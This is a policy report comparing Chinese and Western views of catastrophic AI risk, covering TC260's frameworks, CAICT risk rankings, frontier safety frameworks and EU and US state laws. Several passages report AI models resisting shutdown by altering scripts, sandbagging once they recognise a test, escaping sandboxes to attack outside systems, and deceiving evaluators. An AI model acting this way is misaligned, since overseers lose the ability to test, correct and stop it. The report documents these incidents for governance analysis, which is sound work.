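# Chinese and Western views on catastrophic AI risk, and where common standards might form

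## The risks, the institutions and the words

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm on the scale of mass death, or that people will permanently lose control of it. Officials, scientists and companies in China, the United States and Europe all discuss two dangers: AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and AI systems that nobody can correct or stop. People in China and the West disagree more, often with their own compatriots, about how likely these dangers are, how they rank against others, whether AI development should slow down and who should write the rules. Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. The main Chinese term has no single English equivalent, and people use the word "standard" for at least three things.

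### The risks

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from writing code to answering chemistry questions. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a frontier model in late 2026 but probably won't be in a year.

**Catastrophic risk**, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, is a small part of what people mean by AI risk. The term also covers harms that are real but not catastrophic, such as fraud using a cloned voice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, which includes biological weapons; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic effects, such as job losses. Governments and international bodies nominated the report's advisory panel, and the published list of nominators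 includes China but not the United States.

**Pathogen uplift** is the extra ability an AI model gives a person to make or spread a dangerous germ, compared with what they could do without it. A student who fails to grow a virus with textbooks and a search engine, then succeeds because a chatbot diagnoses each failed step, has received uplift. A trained virologist who gets the same advice may have received none. Uplift is hard to measure because it depends on what the person could have done without the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Policy texts often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

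**Loss of control** is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, an AI system might copy itself onto outside computers and keep working after its owners try to shut it down. Smaller episodes have already occurred. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a Chinese catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, cites industry reports of models that kept running after a shutdown command by altering or disabling the shutdown script. This is not loss of control if the operators can still cut the power, but it is the kind of behaviour that worries people. A related idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

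Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an **open-weight model**, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These parameters are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Users can reach a closed model such as Claude only through services that its developer controls. Open-weight models are not necessarily fully open-source. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the nonprofit Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips.

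### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for accidents and unforeseen problems, and "security" for deliberate abuse or sabotage. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had to choose between the two words when they translated *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The Chinese drafters had used "security" in their own English title and CSET chose "safety" in most places, though neither choice is wrong.

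Chinese official language uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". The English title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses "safety", and the framework's opening principle calls for "equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word is the same in both places. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" and spoke of holding to "the bottom line of security", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). *Anquan* also forms part of the ordinary Chinese terms for cybersecurity, data security and national security. When CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from a government think tank, compares AI safety with cybersecurity and data security, a Chinese reader sees a group of related problems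 rather than the three professions an English reader would see.

The *Security* entry in Decoding China, a glossary of Chinese political terms, explains that China's "comprehensive national security" covers politics, the economy and culture, and that its main purpose is to protect the Communist Party's hold on power. A sentence that challenges the Party can therefore be an *anquan* (safety or security) problem, just as a leaked database or a weapon can.

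TC260's 2024 catalogue of AI risks uses one heading, safety risks in AI applications, for content that threatens "ideological security", help for non-experts who want to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and a future AI that tries to seize control from humans. Elsewhere it counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a safety risk, and TC260 kept that item in the 2026 version.

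The 2025 standard, which companies have to test against, covers a different mixture of risks. Its appendix lists 31 safety risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Later items include age discrimination, disclosure of others' trade secrets and unauthorised use of a person's likeness. The list does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A developer samples its model's output, and at least 90 percent of the samples must contain none of the 31 risks. So when a Chinese company reports a pass under this standard, it has shown a good deal about what its model will say on politics and discrimination, but very little about whether the model could help someone develop a dangerous pathogen.

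English usage is also inconsistent. Western researchers routinely classify bioweapons misuse as "AI safety", although deliberate abuse is a security matter under the distinction above. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### Who makes policy in China

The Party leadership sets the direction. In 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official summary included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges", which the newsletter AI Safety in China identified as the government's first use of that phrase about AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Xi Jinping said at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

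The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) holds most of the day-to-day power. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, a company must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before it can legally launch the model in China.

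TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the CAC's guidance. It drafts most AI safety standards and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. For the 2026 version, it brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies, according to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Framework is not binding, but according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has held back from new hard law since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260's documents instead. China still has no comprehensive AI law. The national legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that nobody has published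 an official draft.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the AI industry, and its think tank CAICT writes guidance for companies. In May 2026 the ministry, the CAC and the state economic planner issued a joint policy on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a fuller text of the same Reuters article, gives the details. The Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian intelligence, sees foreign models as a threat. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Foreign Ministry presents China's position abroad.

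*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of Western AI safety institutes, includes two state-linked laboratories. It lists the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation, and the Beijing Academy of AI for international cooperation. A newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the Western institutes. It gives a platform to a few well-connected people, including, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the State Council adviser Xue Lan. Yao is also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*.

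Companies work within this system more than outside it. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### Who makes policy in the West

The United States has no equivalent of the CAC. The White House sets policy by executive order, and the National Security Council, the State Department and the Defense Department share responsibility for security. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean analysis, points out that state laws and company policies fill gaps in federal law. The Commerce Department is also important because it controls exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models. California stands out among the states for its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which applies to the largest developers.

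The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and a Code of Practice tells companies how they can comply. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a testing and research body without powers to regulate. It helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives it some influence beyond Britain.

Much of the detail comes from the companies. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These plans tie stronger safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. Most of this risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

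### Three meanings of "standard"

In this report, a common standard is a definition, test, safeguard or reporting rule that both China and the West apply, whether or not a treaty requires it. The word "standard" on its own can mean a technical document, a test method or a law.

Standards bodies publish technical documents, such as the Chinese standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory. The American AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 offers similar voluntary guidance. Standards bodies can copy from each other or agree on a definition without a treaty.

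Governments can share a test method without a treaty, as UK AISI and the US government's CAISI did in July 2026 when they jointly examined the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model. They published the result as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If Chinese laboratories ran the same test and accepted the same scoring, it would be a common standard in the full sense.

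Common rules with legal force are harder to establish. Each government can write its own, and two governments could write the same rule in parallel. Companies sometimes do part of the work of connecting different governments' rules. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a single Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both California's act and the EU's Code. But states need an agreement, though not always a formal treaty, to create a rule that one government can hold another to or a duty to warn a foreign government of an accident.

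In China, guidance can easily become law. GB/T 45654 is only a recommendation, but it supports the filing process that companies must complete before launch. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out its first Framework only four months after releasing the Framework. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first such standard, according to The Standard.

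### The frontier in late 2026

American closed models lead Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, by some months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In 2026, CAISI estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

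Lower figures usually measure something else. Mozilla's September 2026 estimate of 4.4 months, for example, compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. China's best models lead the open group, but some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's large Qwen 4, and American companies also release open weights.

The gap seems to have grown during the autumn. In September the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that change arose because Artificial Analysis revised its tests in between. The same article puts the possible lag at up to nine months and attributes it to tighter American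 controls on chips and new defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output).

How much a lead of this size matters is both a political and a technical question. In the essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the research institute GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer.

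## The Chinese official view: a governable technology that must stay under human control

Chinese officials mostly describe advanced AI as a powerful technology that a capable state can govern. They accept that it could help terrorists build weapons and that people could lose control of it. Their answer is to write technical standards, test models, give developers duties and plan for emergencies while continuing to develop AI. Reuters, in the article that The Standard carried, described this view of AI as "powerful but governable" and contrasted it with the American argument over whether frontier AI threatens humanity's existence.

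There is a good case for this view. Companies have to file their models before launch, so the state already has a chance to stop a dangerous product. Technical documents are also easier to update than laws. A statute written when people worried about chatbots would have needed amending once companies began selling agents, whereas TC260 has issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The state can also adjust safeguards by degrees. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, made this point in an interview with state television, published in English as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He sees no fixed balance between safety and innovation, and thinks the strength of safeguards should follow the level of risk that people find as the technology develops.

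In the 2026 version, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" and, in the same sentence, makes preventing risk its starting point and goal. On the official view, these aims are compatible because a state that can find the dangerous systems has no need to hold back the harmless ones. This argument depends on regulators finding the dangerous systems in time.

### Three classes of risk

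The Framework is the fullest statement of the official view. It lists risks, technical countermeasures for them, and governance measures for ministries and companies. In the 2026 text, TC260 sorts the risks into three classes.

Inherent risks come from weaknesses in the AI's own models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. They include poisoned training data and models that invent facts. TC260 also includes models that break rules to finish a task. Such a model might take system permissions that nobody gave it, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

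Application risks arise when people use AI, misuse it or connect it to other systems. The 2026 list of these risks begins with agents, followed by robots and cyberattacks. For instance, an attacker could steal an agent's credentials or corrupt its memory.

Derivative risks, which TC260 also calls "secondary" in its English headings, are the wider effects of AI on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. The extreme case is AI that escapes human control altogether.

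In 2025 TC260 expanded its entry on weapons of mass destruction, which it had listed as an application risk the year before. In the translation that Sheehan and Singer quote, it warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This refers to losing control of dangerous knowledge, though an English reader could easily take it to mean losing control of a machine. TC260 worries that extremists could get such knowledge through models that retrieve documents while composing an answer. Its main remedy is for developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer think the entry may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

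Other parts of the government have been less thorough. In November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues mentioned no risks from AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China suggests that the drafters singled out chemicals to highlight a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just co-hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

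The other kind of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, appears in all three of TC260's risk classes. TC260 treats a model that disables its own shutdown script as an inherent flaw, an agent that starts attacking other computers while pursuing a legitimate task as an application risk, and an AI that breaks free of humanity as a derivative risk. Separating these cases lets engineers treat the smaller failures as defects and fix them, but it also makes it easier to overlook that the smaller failures may be early forms of the large one.

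### How the Framework changed from 2024 to 2026

In the first version, TC260 said that loss of control could not be ruled out. According to The Straits Times' summary, a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. AI Safety in China described the document at the time as the country's first framework of its kind and noted its substantial treatment of frontier risks. But it contained few instructions, and Geopolitechs called it a "declaration" and its successor an "instruction manual".

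In 2025 TC260 added to the scenario that the AI's intelligence might make a sudden "leap", larger than anyone expected, before it gathered resources and sought power. This version is harder to reconcile with the official view than the 2024 one, because yearly updates to the Framework can probably keep pace with abilities that grow gradually, but a leap could happen between two updates.

TC260 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and an appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix's first item is human control, which requires that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", which are effectively emergency stops. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival and the possibility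 of AI "breaking loose". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in another official explainer that the 2025 version had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer treat such explainers as useful but imperfect guides to what regulators will do.

The other large addition in 2025 was a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A translation app with a few hundred users would presumably rank low on all three factors, and an autonomous system that manages a national power grid would rank high. TC260 left the details to the regulators of each industry. Ten days after publication it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". OhmyNews reports that the 2026 version has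 five grades, with detailed rules for each industry to follow.

Two of the three factors concern how people use a system. They work well for AI used in hospitals and power grids, but less well for a model that could teach someone to make a pathogen, because a single user would be enough to cause the harm and the model's official purpose might be homework help. Unless regulators weight the intelligence factor heavily, such a model could receive a low risk grade.

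By 2026, TC260 was writing in the preface to version 3.0 that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, that this improvement is speeding up, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control. The comparable passage in 2024 was about some future AI. In boxed texts on recent incidents, TC260 describes not only the models that resisted shutdown but also models that deliberately did worse on a task once they recognised it as a test, and models that broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores.

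Most of the new practical material concerns agents. The appendix on managing their risks takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, compared with about three for the appendix on grading. OhmyNews compares the agent appendix to a personnel system. An organisation gives each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, requires a person to approve high-risk operations, and withdraws the agent's credentials when it retires it. The comparison is a good one because none of these controls requires knowing the agent's goals, just as a bank can require a second signature on large payments without knowing a clerk's intentions.

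### What leaders have said

Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. He spent much of the speech on other matters, including help for developing countries.

Xi Jinping's speech to the same conference a year later carried more weight. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reported that it was the first time he had attended in person. Most of his earlier remarks on AI had reached outsiders only as summaries of closed meetings. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified the speech as Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular, though in January 2026 he had raised loss of control of future technologies in general. Kendra Schaefer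 of the consultancy Trivium China noted that he also asked for new laws, emergency response mechanisms and technical systems to monitor risk. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

It's less clear what Xi meant by control. Arcesati points out that "controllable" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal had published an essay in which human control also meant preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. A year earlier, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reported that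 Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI. It therefore used the everyday meaning, which covers both a thing that stops behaving as intended and people who can no longer direct it.

The CAC official Wang Lihong was more concrete on 1 September 2026, when she called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real production systems, according to The Standard. A sandbox here is an isolated computer environment for testing, though Chinese policy documents also use the word for a regulatory trial, in which a company may try out a product under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. Such an attack had already happened in July, when agents from OpenAI escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Wang's remarks are the best evidence that at least part of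 the regulator uses "loss of control" in roughly the same sense as Western safety researchers.

Observers differ on why the leadership's language has changed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina collection that officials saw the safety of foundation models (the large general models that other products build on) as a distant matter while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China has more reason to worry and more to gain abroad from looking responsible. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that the leadership had opened AI safety for discussion but hadn't made up its mind about it. That seems the safest reading of the speeches, though the speaker was describing the period before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and Xi's July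 speech suggests that the leadership's position has shifted somewhat since then.

### What binds developers and what doesn't

*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) describes Chinese AI policy as a set of layers, from binding regulation to voluntary measures. Most of what China has written about catastrophic risk is in the less binding layers.

The generative AI rules and the filing process are binding and give the CAC real power over products, but the tests behind them mostly concern matters other than catastrophic risk. When TC260 published the final versions of its first national standards on AI security in 2025, AI Safety in China noted that they addressed current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

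The legislature has also added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. AI Safety in China interprets the clause mainly as a signal of how important AI has become, and finds that it places no new obligations on developers.

The May 2026 policy on agents comes closest to an existing rule on loss of control. The three agencies that issued it named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say over them. The policy's legal force is uncertain. The Straits Times calls the document "guidelines", while The Standard calls it both "policy" and "rules". A duty to "improve" an ability is also hard to enforce without a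 standard for how good it must be.

The mandatory national standard on agent safety, which China is still drafting, could supply that measure. TC260's earlier research suggests what it may contain. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which TC260 identified 11 threats to agents' perception, planning, memory and action. Most were everyday operational problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. TC260 also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If the drafters turn those recommendations into requirements with pass marks, China will have a binding rule on part of the control problem. The rule might not apply to a frontier model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

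Emergency planning has also advanced. In September 2025 TC260 issued practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Two months later, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises, went further and proposed international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models when a catastrophic risk is identified. AI Safety in China warns against reading too much into this proposal, because the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (James Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI catastrophe to match the most severe tier of China's national plan for natural disasters. It notes that TC260 had already called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks. The 2026 version of TC260's document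 still refers to studying such guidelines.

A comprehensive AI law could tie these pieces together. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Two groups of legal scholars then wrote their own model laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the groups, argued in a 2025 essay against developing AI first and regulating it later. He wants the law to cover AI systems from design to retirement. He also proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a specific high-risk technology, but only under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

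Zhou's proposal shows that the official view allows for stopping some development, and that a well-placed Chinese scholar can argue for this in public. He concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. The government may be growing more interested in one. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, and in October AI Safety in China again reported on expert drafts.

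### Objections and the Chinese answers

The Framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler in the Chinese version of his interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He argues that regulators can measure companies against it, so a sensible company will measure itself first, and users will trust a company that does. This is plausible in a country where one regulator decides which models may launch. Some of the labelling standards that grew out of the first version are already in force. Sheehan and Singer also find signs that TC260 writes mainly for a domestic audience and not for diplomatic effect. For example, it published the 2025 version during China's own cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly.

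Chinese officials admit that their system for testing AI is unfinished. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told China Central Television in September 2026 that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. In the same broadcast, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended system, in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would re-examine some of them. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this.

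More seriously, enforcement has centred on content. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, likewise found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

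Chinese experts have a reply to this kind of criticism. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many of them feel that China has already built a fairly comprehensive system across many agencies and industries, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some ask why the Americans should lead the conversation on safety at all. This is a fair point about institutions, but it doesn't show that China's institutions look for the right things. A regulator experienced in spotting forbidden political content doesn't necessarily know how to test whether a model will help with virology.

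China can test for other dangers, at least for hacking. In November 2025 CAICT published safety tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced methods to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. The tests support the official view that AI is governable, because a state-affiliated body looked for a danger and measured it, but they also show that developers had already released models with weak safeguards.

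The same CAICT publication contains the ranking that Western critics find most revealing. CAICT proposed setting priorities by how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
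| High | High | High | Risk already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Chatbots that leak data in some industries |
| Medium to low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited in scope | Not specified | Early in some cases | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

In late 2025 a leading state think tank ranked the loss of human control over AGI below data leaks from chatbots, partly because of its scoring method. A danger from a technology that doesn't exist yet scores low on both likelihood and maturity, so even the worst possible outcome ends up in the lower half of the table. This is a reasonable way to divide inspectors' time among ordinary harms, but a poor way to decide when to start preparing for something irreversible.

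CAICT partly answers this by saying that such risks still need long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI improves. Its method would also raise the ranking if the facts changed, and by TC260's own account they have. Anyone who took the incidents in the 2026 Framework seriously would have to rate loss of control as more likely than CAICT did in 2025. AI Safety in China found no discussion of CBRN weapons in the CAICT report, which is harder to explain because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about their importance.

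TC260's own list of incidents raises the hardest problem for the official view. If some models recognise a test and hide what they can do, passing the test is weak evidence of safety, and the official approach relies heavily on testing. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. Its best reply is probably the agent appendix, because narrow permissions and human approval can limit the damage even when tests miss something. But these controls have to hold against a capable model, and the record so far is mixed. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox that the UK AI Security Institute was using to test it.

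## The Western safety view: tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities and slow down if they fail

Western safety researchers, several leading companies and European regulators want developers to test each new model for a few dangerous abilities before release and hold it back if its safeguards fall short. A model's official purpose matters little in this approach, unlike in TC260's grading scheme.

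Companies began to work this way voluntarily in 2023. Parts of the practice have since become law in Europe and in three American states. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and argued that AI development itself needs limits.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic describes its policy as based on "if-then" commitments, which require the company to add stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of capability. Its rules on biological weapons follow this pattern.

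A company starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what stops them today. In biology, the usual worry is someone with a little scientific training who wants to spread a dangerous germ but lacks the practical skill to grow one.

The next step is to set a capability threshold, the point at which a model would remove that obstacle. Anthropic describes it in short as "biological science capabilities that could assist in the creation of dangerous weapons". A textbook could also assist, so the policy has to be more precise. In the March 2025 version, Anthropic set the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such weapons.

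Testers then try to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. They might ask it to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, or compare people who use it with people who don't. When the results are unclear, companies often assume that the model has reached the threshold.

A model that crosses the dangerous-capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's protections at this level include classifiers, access controls and security controls. The classifiers are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The security controls guard the model's parameters, because anyone who stole the parameters could remove the other protections.

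Last, the company decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Since version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to keep at least the protections just described once a model reaches its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. The version of the policy that took effect in July also has rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

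Anthropic sets a firm minimum for safeguards against biological misuse, but on loss of control it mostly promises disclosure and stated goals. GovAI reports that when a model becomes capable of high-stakes sabotage, the company will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. When AI can automate much of Anthropic's research, the company will pursue the relevant goals on a public roadmap. The difference may be because developers know how to block questions about virology but don't yet have an equally dependable way to restrain a model that works against them.

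The thresholds are also hard to word. In April 2026, Anthropic had to clarify the threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, after readers found the definition unclear.

### What happened when a model crossed a line

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model, where the dangerous ability was hacking, shows what a framework can do. According to the definitions quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, a "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks. A "Critical" model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

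In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the pace of the company's development to new safeguards. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company then set out the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

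The framework did slow OpenAI down, at least for some weeks, but OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself. It was also rewriting the whole framework at the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had good reason to, since much of the text dated from 2023. But a company's promise is weaker than it appears if the company can rewrite its rules just as its models reach the thresholds.

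### How the practice became law

The EU has gone furthest in turning the frameworks into legal duties. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
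- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories to the Code decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They must then judge each model against that limit, and may go ahead with developing, selling or using it only if the risks are acceptable. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

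The American state laws cover fewer companies and require less of them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons and models that evade their developer's control. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties in New York. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

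| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test and secure models, report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
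| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

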